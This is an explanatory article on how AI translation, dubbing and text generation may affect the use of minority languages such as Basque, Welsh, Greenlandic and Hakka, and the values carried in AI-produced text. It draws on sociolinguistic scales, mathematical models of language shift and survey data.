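# AI and minority languages: effects on their use and on the values in translated and generated text

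## What keeps a minority language in use, and where AI enters

A minority language has fewer or less powerful speakers than another language in the same territory. Welsh is a minority language in Wales, where nearly everyone speaks English, and Basque is one on both sides of the Spanish-French border. The dominant language is the larger or more prestigious one in each place, which is English in Wales and Spanish or French in the Basque case. Legal definitions are narrower. The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, a 1992 treaty, covers only languages that a state's own nationals have traditionally used on its territory, as Cuesta explains in *La IA en el futur de les llengües europees no hegemòniques* (2026), a Catalan study of AI and Europe's smaller languages. The charter leaves out dialects and the languages of migrants.

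Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now translate, dub and write in many minority languages, although nearly all of them were trained mostly on text in English and a few other large languages. This raises two questions that people often confuse. One is whether speakers use a minority language more or less once AI systems can work in it, and the other is whether AI-produced text in a language such as Basque or Greenlandic reflects the values of English-speaking societies.

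A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech for training AI systems, and many widely spoken languages fit that description. Cuesta's examples are Burmese and Swahili, which have tens of millions of speakers. Catalan is a minority language in Spain, but the low-resource label fits it less and less because a public programme called AINA has built up so much Catalan data.

### Why the home matters most

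In language shift, a community comes to use another language in place of its own, usually over generations. The original language tends to lose uses before it loses speakers. Linguists call the settings in which people choose a language its domains of use, such as home, school, work, worship and online life. Lewis and Simons (2010), in *Assessing Endangerment*, describe a domain as a social habit that ties a language to certain people, places and topics, so that people expect it there. When the habit weakens at work or in the shops, parents notice that the language has become less useful. Some decide that their children would do better with the other language, and the next generation has fewer speakers.

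The sociolinguist Joshua Fishman, who came from a family of Yiddish activists, spent decades asking where a community can interrupt this process, and concluded that it was in the family. In *Maintaining Languages*, a 1995 speech, he argued that children acquire a mother tongue in infancy and in intimacy, outside any programme. School, by contrast, takes up some hours a day for some years, and many more years pass before pupils have children of their own. Unless they have people to talk to and things to talk about in the language throughout that time, they will not have the language to pass on.

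Fishman's main example was Irish. He said that after about 75 years of work by revivalists, who had relied on schools and state money, the share of people in Ireland with Irish as their mother tongue had fallen from five percent to three, while the share who could understand it had risen to two-thirds. *What Do You Lose When You Lose Your Language?*, an earlier speech by Fishman, retells a story from the psychologist John MacNamara. After a shopkeeper scolded MacNamara and his sister for speaking English, she asked her brother, "Is Irish really for talking?" She had thought of it as a school subject, like geography.

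Fishman's emphasis on transmission between generations rests on case studies, thirteen of which he knew in depth by his own count. He did not say that communities could do without schools, and he thought Irish would be in worse shape without the revivalists' work. He also knew that the revival of Hebrew as a spoken language began with teachers. The first children to grow up speaking modern Hebrew learned it in communal children's homes because their parents did not speak it. But those parents had broken with their old society and were building a new one, which a language policy could hardly be expected to bring about. According to the *Endangered Languages* page of Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, the general consensus is that transmission between generations is the key factor in judging how safe an endangered language is.

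### Grading a language

Language vitality is how securely people use a language and pass it on. Fishman created an eight-level scale for measuring it in 1991. Lewis and Simons expanded this to thirteen levels in the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS), where a lower number means a stronger language.

| Level | Label | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | International, National, Regional, Trade | People use the language beyond its home community, from world business (0) down to local trade (3) |
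| 4 | Educational | Schools teach reading and writing in it |
| 5 | Written | All generations speak it, and some people write it with little institutional help |
| 6a | Vigorous | All generations speak it, and children learn it as their first language |
| 6b | Threatened | All generations speak it, but only some parents pass it on |
| 7 | Shifting | Parents speak it among themselves but not to their children |
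| 8a | Moribund | Only grandparents still speak it actively |
| 8b | Nearly extinct | The few speakers left are grandparents or older and rarely get to use it |
| 9 | Dormant | Nobody is fluent, but a community still identifies with it |
| 10 | Extinct | Nobody identifies with it |

An assessor assigns a language its level by working through a short decision tree. The first question is whether the language is a historical memory, a symbol of heritage, a language of the home, or a common language that outsiders also learn. The level of a common language is set by how official it is. The level of a home language depends on literacy if all parents pass the language on, and otherwise on the age of the youngest proficient speakers.

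Basque's rating can depend heavily on how an assessor answers the opening question. Many people learn Basque as a second language and a regional government runs services in it, so an assessor could call it a common language with regional status, which is level 2 and counts as safe. An assessor who treats it as a home language would find that some parents don't pass it on and would rate it 6b, threatened. Both readings are defensible. Lewis and Simons said that their scale still needed empirical testing.

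UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003) assesses a language on nine factors, most of them graded from 0 to 5, and advises against adding the grades together. The first is transmission of the language between generations. Others include the number of speakers, changes in where the language is used, teaching materials, official policy and the community's own attitudes.

Factor 5, "Response to New Domains and Media", is the factor that most obviously covers AI. A language scores 5 if people use it in all new domains and 0 if they use it in none. UNESCO's experts wrote that new media usually extend the reach of the dominant language, even when the smaller language keeps its existing domains. They also warned against counting mere presence. A language with half an hour of radio a week has entered broadcasting but scores only a 2 or a 3. The same caution applies to a chatbot that can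 answer in Welsh if hardly anyone writes to it in Welsh.

### From Basque television to a few villages in Tibet

Basque, Welsh and Catalan have their own public schools and broadcasters, which most minority languages lack. According to the Basque Government's *Significant data*, 71% of non-university students in the Basque Autonomous Community (the largest of the Basque territories) were taught in Basque in 2023/24. In 2021, 74.5% of people aged 16 to 24 there could speak the language, against 36.2% of all those over 16. Yet across the whole Basque Country, only 12.6% of conversations in the street were in Basque.

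Schools got more young people speaking Basque, whereas in Ireland knowledge of Irish rose and use stayed flat. *Use Basque as much as or more than Spanish* (2023), from Eustat, the Basque statistics office, gives survey results for bilingual people only. Among those aged 16 to 24, 48.4% used Basque at least as much as Spanish in 1991, and 45.0% did in 2021. That rate barely changed, but the bilingual share of young people roughly tripled, from about a quarter to about three quarters. So something like one in eight of all young people used Basque at least as much as Spanish in 1991, and one in three did thirty years later.

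Basque is still not the easy choice for its speakers. In Ara's newspaper interview *Imanol Larrea* (2026), Larrea, who directs a Basque sociolinguistics centre, says that use of Basque has stagnated at 13%. Larrea says school alone cannot fix this, because every Basque speaker also speaks Spanish (or French, north of the border) and many speak that language better than Basque. Larrea would love the Basque channel ETB1 to match the Catalan channel TV3 in programming and audience.

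Even with TV3, however, the share of people in Catalonia who use Catalan as their habitual language fell from 36.1% in 2018 to 32.6% in 2023, as reported in Diari Catalunya's *Catalonia loses habitual Catalan speakers according to the latest Linguistic Usage Survey*. Some of that drop may reflect new arrivals who never spoke Catalan, who lower the share even if no family gives the language up.

In Wales, the number of people aged three and over who said they could speak Welsh fell from 562,000 in 2011 to 538,000 in 2021, with the loss concentrated among children, according to ITV News' *Census 2021 revealed* (2022). Welsh Government figures from the same census show that parents are less likely to pass on Welsh when only one of them speaks it. In those couples, 45% of three- and four-year-olds could speak Welsh if the Welsh-speaking parent was the mother, and 34% if it was the father. The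 census recorded whether people could speak Welsh but not how often they did, as the Welsh Government points out.

Greenlandic has about 55,000 speakers, some 10,000 of them in Denmark, and has been the sole official language of Greenland since 2009, according to *Greenland*, a profile by UArctic, a network of northern universities. It is the majority language in Greenland but a very small one within the Danish realm, and Danish remains an important route to higher education. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes how schools, media and officials use a standard based on the west-coast dialect, while the eastern variety, Tunumiisut, and the far-northern one, Inuktun, get no institutional support, although speakers of the three have trouble understanding one another. An AI system that handles Greenlandic will most likely have learned the western standard.

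Several thousand people speak Manegacha in a few villages in Qinghai province, on the northeastern Tibetan plateau. It is a Mongolic language unrelated to Tibetan, but its speakers live among Tibetans, and some parents now bring up their children in Tibetan. The Chinese state runs no schools or broadcasts in Manegacha. Tibetan is the only minority language it supports in the area, and it has been reducing that support in favour of Mandarin. Manegacha would rate about 6b on the EGIDS scale. People rarely write it, so an AI developer would find almost no text to train on.

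Icelandic serves as a comparison because it is small but not a minority language. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, and Icelanders use the language in parliament, at university and at home. Some Icelanders warn that AI could weaken it. If it does, a lack of official status cannot be the reason.

AI has already reached several of these languages. According to Punt TIC, a Catalan digital-training network, a February 2026 conference on languages and AI covered a translation tool at the Greenlandic newspaper Sermitsiaq, a Basque chatbot called kAIxo, a Welsh project called Macsen, and Iceland's work with OpenAI.

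### How the systems produce text and speech

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text cut into short pieces called tokens. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After the Welsh word "bore" (morning), for instance, the next word is often "da" (good), because "bore da" means "good morning". If the model gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

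Training reduces the total penalty over all tokens, so a language that supplies one token in ten thousand has very little influence on the result. But languages share most of the model's parameters, so what the model learns from English about grammar, medicine or how a story goes is available when it writes Welsh. Without this sharing, an LLM could hardly write in a low-resource language at all, but the sharing also plausibly brings English habits into the text it writes in that language.

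A pretrained model only continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer. Developers train it on example replies, then have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model towards the ones that rate higher. Through these examples and ratings, somebody's idea of a good answer enters the system quite directly. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (Koc, 2025) outlines an extra step often used for endangered languages, in which developers fine-tune a model pretrained on general text by training it further on a smaller set of material in the language.

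Machine translation developed separately from LLMs. The standard neural system learns from parallel text, a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. Its encoder converts the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context, and its decoder uses those numbers to write the translation token by token. LLMs can also translate, and many services now use them for this.

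Parallel text between two small languages hardly exists, and one common way round this is pivot translation, which goes through a third language, usually English. Catalan has an informal *tu* and a polite *vostè* for "you", and Welsh has *ti* and *chi*, but English has only "you". When a Catalan sentence is translated into Welsh through English, the English version loses this distinction, and the system has to guess between *ti* and *chi*.

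Automatic dubbing chains three systems. Speech recognition turns the soundtrack into a transcript with timings. Machine translation puts the transcript into the target language, often under a length limit so that each new line fits the time the actor took to say the original. Speech synthesis then reads the translation aloud, sometimes in an imitation of the original speaker's voice, and some products redraw the lips to match. A speech recognition error carries through to the translation and the dubbed audio. Tone and accent are mostly lost in the transcript, because ordinary writing does not record them, unless the synthesis stage also uses the original audio. Some newer systems go from speech to speech without a full transcript.

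### Facts, manner and values

A text can state facts, and it has a manner, which covers dialect, politeness and tone. It also carries values, meaning what it presents as good, proper or shameful. Translation can keep any of these and lose the others.

In an invented children's story from east Greenland, a hunter brings home a seal and shares the meat with the neighbours before the family eats. The seal and the sea ice are facts, while the eastern dialect and the way the children address their grandfather are manner. The idea that a decent person shares first is a value, which the story may never state. A family in Copenhagen could tell the story in Danish and keep the lesson about sharing, though not the Greenlandic. An LLM could also write a new seal-hunting story in flawless Greenlandic whose hero gets ahead by selling the catch for more than any rival. That story would use the language,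 and a child might well learn words from it, but its lesson would be different.

These categories sometimes overlap. A polite pronoun is a matter of manner, but a society that requires it for grandparents is also expressing a view about them. The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence, because neither EGIDS nor the UNESCO factors measure what people say in a language. The story in perfect Greenlandic would count in the language's favour on both.

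In his 1994 speech, Fishman said that most of a culture is in its language, including its laws, proverbs, prayers and "way of valuing", and that the culture could not be handed on without that language. But later in the speech he observed that when a language dies, its people carry on in the new one and come to feel that they can be Seneca or Blackfoot in English. He counted this as one reason old languages are so hard to bring back.

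## Theory: how translation and AI could speed or slow language shift

Much of the mathematics of language shift starts from a one-page model that two applied mathematicians published in 2003. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, imagined a population in which everybody speaks exactly one of two languages and anybody may talk to anybody else. People drift towards the language with more speakers and higher status, where status means the social or economic opportunities that a language brings. If x is the share of people who speak language X, the model is

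dx/dt = (1 − x) · x^a · s − x · (1 − x)^a · (1 − s)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the share changes. The number s, between 0 and 1, is the status of X relative to the other language, Y, so 0.5 means the two are equal. The first term on the right is the share of people who speak Y, 1 − x, multiplied by the rate at which each switches to X, x^a · s. The second term covers people who switch from X to Y in the same way.

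The exponent a sets how strongly a language's pull depends on its share of speakers. If a were 1, a language with 10% of the speakers would have 10% of the pull it would have if everyone spoke it. With a at 1.31, it has about 5%, so a small language has less pull than its share of speakers would suggest.

Abrams and Strogatz collected data on endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine, and fitted the curve to each decline by adjusting a and s. Some of the records were thin, and for Quechua in Huánuco, Peru, they reconstructed the history from the share of Catholic masses offered in the language. To their surprise, a was roughly the same everywhere, averaging 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Stauffer and Schulze report in *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages* that the status values for Welsh,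 Scottish Gaelic and Quechua lay between 0.26 and 0.46.

### The tipping share

The share of X stops changing when arrivals equal departures. This obviously happens at x = 0 and x = 1, where one language has everybody. To find any other balance point, divide both terms by x(1 − x), which leaves

s · x^(a−1) = (1 − s) · (1 − x)^(a−1)

and then rearrange:

x/(1 − x) = ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(a−1))

When a is above 1, this balance point is unstable. A language slightly above it gains speakers, which makes it more attractive, so it keeps gaining them until the other language disappears. *Dynamics of two languages competing on a network* (2021) contains the same formula in different notation.

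If a language has status 0.4 and a is 1.31, the right-hand side is 1.5 to the power of 3.23, or about 3.7, so x is about 0.79. The language therefore needs about 79% of all speakers to keep its share from shrinking. By the same formula, a language with 20% of speakers needs a status above about 0.61 to grow, so it would have to be clearly more useful than the dominant language.

These thresholds depend strongly on a. If a is 1.06, one standard deviation lower, the language with status 0.4 would need over 99% of speakers. If a is 1.56, one standard deviation higher, it would need 67%. If a were below 1, both languages would survive whatever their status, according to *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021), but the historical fits put a above 1.

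The good fit to past declines is limited evidence for the model. Abrams and Strogatz picked the status value s that reproduced each decline instead of measuring status, so a low s partly restates that the language was losing speakers. *Principles of parametric estimation in modeling* makes a similar general complaint, that modellers struggle to give such parameters an explicit meaning. The model's most serious flaw here is its assumption that everyone speaks only one language. Nearly all Welsh speakers also speak English, so they do not have to give up Welsh to gain English.

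Abrams and Strogatz thought that most bilingual societies had until recently been two separate populations, whose languages had only just begun to compete. They thought that governments could change the outcome. Quebec had slowed the decline of French through policy, education and advertising, all of which raise s in the model. When Abrams and Strogatz added a feedback that adjusts s, a mixed population became stable.

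### Adding people who speak both languages

The original model doesn't fit Galicia, in northwest Spain, because most people there spoke both Galician and Spanish. Mira and Paredes (2008), in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, added a bilingual group. People still take up the other language at a rate that depends on its status and its number of speakers, with bilinguals now counted as speakers of both languages. But a fraction k of those who take up the other language keep their first one and become bilingual, while the remaining 1 − k abandon it. Mira and Paredes treat k as a measure of how similar the two languages are, since a Galician speaker can learn Spanish far more easily than a Quechua speaker can.

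Writing y for the share who speak only Y, the equation for those who speak only X becomes

dx/dt = c · [(1 − x)(1 − k) · s · (1 − y)^a − x · (1 − s) · (1 − x)^a]

where c sets the speed, and a mirror-image equation governs y. Everyone else is bilingual. With k at zero and no bilinguals, this is the Abrams–Strogatz model again.

For each level of status there is a minimum k, below which the lower-status language dies out and above which both languages can survive alongside a lasting bilingual group. Mira and Paredes fitted Galician data from before 1978, when political support for the language began to grow, and got a = 1.50, s = 0.26 and k = 0.80. With that a and s, the minimum k is about 0.86, so Galician would eventually have disappeared at its old status despite its similarity to Spanish.

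In a later fit, Seoane and Mira (2017) compared age groups in a 2008 survey (*Modeling the life and death of competing languages from a physical and mathematical perspective*). With a = 1.31, they got k = 0.71 and a much higher status for Galician, 0.46. These values allow both languages to survive, probably with more people who speak only Spanish than people who speak only Galician. Galician's higher status seems to explain the change, since k was lower than in the earlier fit, although the two fits used different data and exponents.

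Other bilingual models give different results. Seoane and Mira describe one by Minett and Wang in which only monolinguals attract new speakers and one language always dies. Coexistence depends on whether Spanish speakers see bilingual neighbours as a reason to learn Galician, a question about attitudes that census figures can't settle.

The Mira–Paredes equations also don't match the situation of Basque and Welsh. In these equations some bilinguals always drop the dominant language, so the model can never settle into a state where every minority-language speaker is bilingual. Basque is already in that state. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* raises the same problem with another bilingual model and proposes an alternative that includes people's preference for a language and how easy the other one is to learn. A newer model, in *Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling* (Ammosov,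 Efendiev and Grenoble, 2025), groups people by the language they identify with, and in some of its simulations the languages rise and fall in cycles.

### Where translation could enter the equations

None of these equations has a term for translation, so they can only illustrate AI's possible effects, not predict them. AI would most obviously act through status, s, which physicists treat as one number standing for many factors, as in *Modeling two-language competition dynamics* (2012). Being able to fill in a tax form or talk to a phone in Welsh could plausibly be one of those factors. Schneider, in *Multilingualism and AI*, expects convenient language technology to affect how people value different ways of speaking, but does not say that small languages will gain. AI might also raise k, if it makes living with two languages easier.

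The more radical possibility is that translation makes numbers matter less. In the Abrams–Strogatz model a big language attracts people because it has more speakers, who are presumably more people to talk to, read and sell to. Suppose that software translated everything perfectly in both directions. A speaker of either language could then reach everybody, so both x^a and (1 − x)^a would become 1. The equation would shrink to

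dx/dt = (1 − x) · s − x · (1 − s) = s − x

and the share of X would settle at s. A language with status 0.4 would end up with 40% of the population from any starting point, where the original model would have let it die at any share below 79%.

If translation works only from Welsh into English, English speakers can read everything in Welsh but Welsh speakers get nothing new, so only (1 − x)^a becomes 1. The smaller language then dies out from any starting share unless its status is above about 0.67, which is worse than having no translation.

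No data support either version. The first also breaks Abrams and Strogatz's sensible rule that nobody takes up a language with no speakers. Still, comparing the two shows that the direction of translation could matter as much as its quality.

### Isolation, roads and translation

Some researchers worry that translation will remove a barrier that has protected small communities. The mathematical case for this comes from models that include where speakers live. In a simulation described by Seoane and Mira, a language with status 0.45 displaces the other if its speakers live close together, but dies out if the same speakers start out scattered. Both languages survive only where a barrier such as mountains or water keeps people from mixing. In a well-known model of culture by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, separate cultures likewise survive only if contact between them stays low.

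In *Geographical modelling of language decline*, Brown and Wrathmall (2023) simulated how English replaced Cornish over several centuries. In their model of Cornwall, people mostly interact with others within a few kilometres. With no bias towards either language, the uneven spread of population held English back and a stable border formed. Cornish vanished, as it did in reality, only when they added a bias towards English. They used the modern population map because early ones don't exist, and they note that nothing in the model is specific to language. They also cite research linking denser roads and easier terrain to greater language endangerment.

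The same mechanism has operated on a larger scale in Iceland. Global Voices' *Will Icelanders One Day Ditch Their Language for English?* (2015) describes how American troops during the war, and later air travel, satellite television and the internet, ended the isolation that had protected Icelandic.

Weber (2020), in *The 2020s political economy of machine translation*, argues that language barriers make trade and cooperation more expensive but also let ideas, religions and customs develop separately. Weber compares machine translation with container shipping, which lowered some barriers far more than others. Developers have much more training data for pairs of large languages, so Weber expected communication between speakers of those languages to improve most.

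A new road brings in people who speak the dominant language, and somebody has to learn the other's language before they can talk. A translation system, however, lets a community read and watch what those people produce without anyone learning a language. So the loss of isolation through translation threatens a community's separate ideas more directly than its language. A village could go on speaking its own language while most of the stories it hears in that language come from somewhere else.

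### If AI works badly in the minority language

Another argument is that people will leave a language in which their tools work badly. Chang (2026) makes this argument about Hakka, a Chinese language with a large community in Taiwan, in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*. Hakka has been losing speakers, and national surveys point to television, migration and mixed marriages as causes. Chang argues that if a task takes less effort in Mandarin or English, people may use those languages for it without valuing Hakka any less.

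Chang turned this and related ideas into eight testable propositions. In them, "grounding" means building a language's internal variety, local knowledge and community authority into an AI system.

| | What Chang expects |
|---|---|
| P1 | The more unevenly AI resources cover languages and dialects, the larger the gaps in how well AI performs and how faithfully it keeps each variety |
| P2 | Among people able and willing to use the minority language, worse AI performance in it causes more switching to the dominant language |
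| P3 | AI rewriting that favours dominant norms removes dialect and cultural markers, even when the meaning stays accurate |
| P4 | Less human writing and more reuse of uniform AI text will leave later resources with less variety, unless people intervene |
| P5 | Better-grounded systems keep more dialect and cultural features than equally accurate systems with weak grounding |
| P6 | Giving the community real authority over evaluation and correction helps find and fix culturally serious errors |
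| P7 | Grounding goes with more access, completed tasks, visibility, participation and new content, within limits set by users' abilities and institutions |
| P8 | Among services that raise use equally, those that keep legitimate alternatives and community control do better on cultural fidelity, as the community judges it |

P2 and P7 concern how much people use the language, while most of the others concern what the AI writes. Chang offers no estimates for any of them. P2 is the most carefully worded, since a fair test would have to account for people's proficiency, the task and the language they already preferred. Multilingual people often switch languages by choice, so Chang counts as harm only the extra switching by people who would rather have carried on in Hakka. Chang wants researchers to follow users over time, as early enthusiasm may wear off.

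Icelanders have made the same argument about a language that has a state's support. Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, warned in 2025 that the spread of AI and English could wipe out Icelandic in as little as a generation. The linguist Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson was worried years earlier, when voice assistants did not understand Icelandic. In *(How) Can Small Languages Survive?*, he asked people to imagine a mother tongue that they could not use for everything, even at home. Quartz's *Iceland's tech imports are killing the Icelandic language* quotes him as fearing that people would ask, "Why bother learning this language".

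It is uncertain whether speaking a dominant language to machines leads people to speak it to each other. A Welsh speaker who asks a chatbot for a recipe in English speaks less Welsh only if she would otherwise have asked her Welsh-speaking mother. Rögnvaldsson's example is stronger than a chatbot at work because the device is in the home, where Fishman thought passing a language on to children succeeds or fails. Even so, parents would have to carry the habit over into how they speak to their children.

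Making AI work equally well in both languages might also not be enough. Even if this somehow made the languages equal in every other respect, status in the Abrams–Strogatz model would be 0.5 and the tipping share would be 50%, so a language with 20% of speakers would still decline, only more slowly.

### Whether good translation makes a common language unnecessary

Nicholas Ostler, a linguist who chaired the Foundation for Endangered Languages, expected translation technology to help small languages. English now serves much of the world as a lingua franca, a language used between people who do not share a mother tongue. *The Last Lingua Franca* (2011), the Philadelphia Inquirer's review of Ostler's book of the same name, describes his forecast that machine translation will become so good that nobody needs a lingua franca, and English will be the last one. Another review, Sugimori's *The last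 lingua franca* (2012), dates this to around the middle of the century. *Laura Marsh Reviews Nicholas Ostler's "The Last Lingua Franca"* explains the appeal for endangered languages, which is that people who now neglect a regional language for English would get the same commercial and cultural opportunities without English.

The main precedent in Ostler's *The Jungle Is Neutral* (2009) is Latin, which printing ought to have helped. People who knew Latin could read and lived all over Europe, and the first printed book was a Latin Bible. But moving books around Europe was expensive, and close to any printer there were more readers of the local language than of Latin. Power was also passing from the clergy to townspeople with a more practical education, and in 1539 the French king required official documents to be in French. Over the next two centuries the book trade moved from Latin to local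 languages, so printing, which had first served the dominant language, ended up helping its rivals.

The languages that took over from Latin, though, were mostly those of strong states. French gained a great deal, and France later used coercive policies against its own minority languages, as the translation scholar Michael Cronin points out. An end to English as the world's common language could likewise leave Spanish just as strong in Bilbao. Basque speakers use Spanish with neighbours, employers and often spouses, and a translation app is an awkward substitute for a language that spouses share.

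Ostler himself raised a second objection in a 2015 column, *The Language Perspective*, which distinguished two uses of machine translation. Readers use it to understand foreign text, and they tolerate mistakes because they want the text. Writers could use it to reach foreigners, but those foreigners never asked for the translation and won't bother with a bad one. The main beneficiaries were therefore people who read English, who could see the whole world in their own language without learning another. That is close to the one-way case in the altered equation, where the smaller language does worst. Better quality weakens this objection, since readers may not notice that a good translation is a translation.

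The journalist Lane Greene argued that Europeans were learning English faster than machine translation could replace it. In *The Great Debate 2* (2018), Ostler replied that Greene had described a growing supply of English teaching, not a growing demand for English. He argued that translation would remove the one remaining reason to work in a global language, and that populism was already making people more local. The distinction between supply and demand is a good one, but it also applies to Ostler's argument, because excellent translation into Basque changes little if Basque speakers are content to read in Spanish.

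### Languages that governments do not support

Gerald Roche, a political scientist, thinks AI will make hardly any difference to thousands of threatened languages. In *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI*, he bases this view on the villages where people speak Manegacha. He reasons that a state that provides no street signs or emergency services in a language won't pay for expensive AI development in it either. Manegacha speakers also face prejudice, both as Tibetans in China and as a minority among Tibetans, and China gives them little room to organise politically. Roche doesn't expect profit-seeking companies to change the prejudice or the political restrictions.

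The point about money is the easiest to challenge. Roche mentions that Google added 110 languages to its translation service in 2024, including Tibetan, and it did not need each government to pay. Manegacha's larger obstacle is the lack of written text to train on. If AI has any effect in these villages, it may well be to make Tibetan and Mandarin more useful, which would be worse for Manegacha than no effect.

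The rest of the case is stronger. Parents who have stopped speaking Manegacha to their children because others look down on it have a problem that no app addresses. The argument applies less to Welsh or Catalan, whose governments will pay for AI and whose schools can use it.

### Translation into and out of a minority language

Irish had state support and still depended on translation. Cronin (1995), writing about Irish in *Altered States*, calls the relationship between minority languages and translation a paradox. Speakers must translate constantly to live a modern life in their language, but so much translation in one direction can make the language less distinct. Irish speakers needed translations of laws, schoolbooks, news reports and weather forecasts, nearly all from English.

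Translators into Irish face a dilemma. If they let English idioms through, Irish gradually becomes an imitation of English with different words. If they keep the English out, critics accuse them of purism, and the language may stop developing. AI does not remove this dilemma, and it greatly increases the amount of text affected. Translation theory may not help, because most theorists work with large languages. Cronin argued in *The cracked looking glass of servants* (2009) that a strategy like keeping a translation deliberately foreign can make sense in a majority language but not in a minority one.

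Translation out of the language has drawbacks too. The poet Biddy Jenkinson refused to let anyone in Ireland translate her poems into English, and called this "a small rude gesture". Another critic whom Cronin quotes, Barra Ó Séaghdha, thought that a poet who works closely with translators might unknowingly start to write what translates well. By 1995 Cronin had also noticed that translated software could reflect its makers' interests. The reference works of the time gave several screens to American presidents and two paragraphs to the European Community, and an Irish edition would have kept those proportions.

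Even an accurate translation can change a judgement. Ostler describes a 1990 report on Eurotra, a European machine translation project. The French text called the work "insuffisant", which suggests that it needed more effort, but the English version called it "inadequate", which sounds like a failure. When the committee met, speakers of Romance languages tended to read the report more positively.

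The Italian novelist and interpreter Diego Marani expects AI translation to make it unnecessary for individuals to study languages. He worries that, although we will be able to read anything, the understanding of other peoples that comes from learning their languages will be in the machines and not in us. *Language loss and AI*, from the Christian communication charity WACC, summarises the essay he published on this in The Guardian in May 2026.

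Translation tools could slow or speed the shift away from minority languages. A Basque speaker would need Spanish less, as Ostler hoped. But Basque gained many of its young speakers through schools, and Catalan depends on newcomers learning it. A Spanish-speaking family in Bilbao whose phones can translate anything has one less reason to choose a Basque school for its children.

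## The historical record: television, dubbing and the internet

Television, dubbing and the internet reached minority-language speakers well before chatbots did. They mostly used a dominant language, though some governments paid for programmes in minority languages. Surveys from those decades show fairly clearly when people stopped learning or using a language, but much less clearly why.

### Roads, schools and 6,511 languages

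The broadest search for causes of language endangerment is *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021). It compared 6,511 languages, over 90% of those spoken in the world, on 51 variables ranging from climate and GDP to school policy. The outcome was each language's level of endangerment on a seven-step version of the EGIDS scale. The statistical model accounted for similarities between related languages and between neighbouring ones, which often have similar levels of endangerment. The study classed 37% of the languages as threatened or worse.

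The best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment. The number of first-language speakers mattered most. Languages were in more danger where roads were denser, people spent more years at school and other languages nearby were endangered. They were in less danger where they bordered many other languages, perhaps because people there often speak several languages without giving up their own.

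Steep terrain made no consistent difference, and island languages were no safer than others, which complicates the argument that isolation protects small languages. Bromham and colleagues suspect that roads harm small languages by connecting remote communities to towns, commerce and central government, whose languages bring jobs. In the competition model, this would be a loss of status for the smaller language.

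Schooling predicted endangerment much better than GDP or life expectancy did, so the link probably doesn't just reflect wealth. Countries with a policy of teaching in minority languages did no better on average, even though the language of the lessons is the obvious explanation for the link. This may be because such policies vary so much. The United States' Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for instance, treated a child's home language mainly as a bridge to English, whereas some schools teach subjects such as maths in Basque. The schooling figures are also national averages, so they can't separate these two kinds of school.

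None of the 51 variables measured television or internet access. Roads and longer schooling often arrived in the same decades as electricity and broadcasting, so their apparent effects may partly be those of media. Bromham and colleagues note that they had to use present-day conditions to explain damage that may be much older, such as massacres or the removal of children from their parents.

### Hakka and Mandarin television

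Television is central to the usual account of Hakka's decline in Taiwan. After the Second World War the government made Mandarin the language of schooling and punished pupils for speaking other languages. Television began in 1962. A puppet show in Hokkien, the island's largest local language, then became hugely popular and set off a small revival of local languages. The government responded with a harsher campaign for Mandarin, and a 1975 law restricted how much programming could be in other languages.

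Wang and Peng (2018), in *A Study on the Causes of Language Loss of Hakka*, used three national surveys to find out when the language was lost. The surveys, from 2004, 2011 and 2016, included 5,536, 17,725 and 19,718 people who identified only as Hakka. These people tend to speak the language better than those who count Hakka as one identity among several. Respondents rated their own ability. The 2016 results look like this:

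| Born | Speak Hakka fluently | Fluent, if both parents are Hakka | Fluent, if one parent is Hakka | Have two Hakka parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 | 76% | 83% | 44% | 83% |
| 1960s | 67% | 80% | 37% | 73% |
| 1970s | 46% | 58% | 28% | 65% |
| 1980s | 30% | 40% | 18% | 58% |
| 1990 or later | 12% | 17% | 9% | 41% |

Wang and Peng attribute the fall among people born in the 1970s to television, the fall among those born in the 1980s to migration out of Hakka districts, and the fall after 1990 to continuing migration and marriages between Hakka and non-Hakka people.

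The argument that television weakened Hakka rests on timing. Schools had pushed Mandarin for two decades before television spread, yet most people who attended them in the 1950s and 1960s still spoke fluent Hakka as adults. Wang and Peng attribute this to children using Mandarin only at school. Television brought Mandarin into the home, and Hakka fluency fell by 21 points (28 in the 2004 survey) in the first generation to grow up when television was everywhere.

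The idea is plausible, but the surveys did not measure how much television people watched. Wang and Peng had also expected television to affect children who were of school age in 1970, and so born in the 1960s, but the steep fall came among people born a decade later. Perhaps it took that long for most families to buy a set.

Mixed marriages explain little of the fall in Hakka fluency among people born in the 1970s. Based on the figures in the table, fluency in that generation would have been only two or three points higher if as many of them had had two Hakka parents as in the generation before. By the same calculation, mixed marriages account for between one and four points of the 18-point fall among people born from 1990 on. Having one non-Hakka parent greatly lowers a child's chance of speaking Hakka, but fluency also fell sharply in families where both parents were Hakka.

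Migration is harder to rule out. Wang and Peng argue that it became important only in the mid-1980s, by which time people born in the 1970s had mostly learned to talk. Part of their argument is that the share of Hakka people living in mainly Hakka districts fell much faster after 1966 than before. They put the earlier fall, from 1928 to 1966, at 7.1 points, but their own table has the share going from 74.8% to 57.7%, which is 17.1 points. Over the next 38 years it fell by 16.1. So Hakka people were leaving at about the same pace before television as after it, and migration could have contributed to the 1970s fall too. (The censuses and surveys defined "Hakka" differently, so the comparison is rough.)

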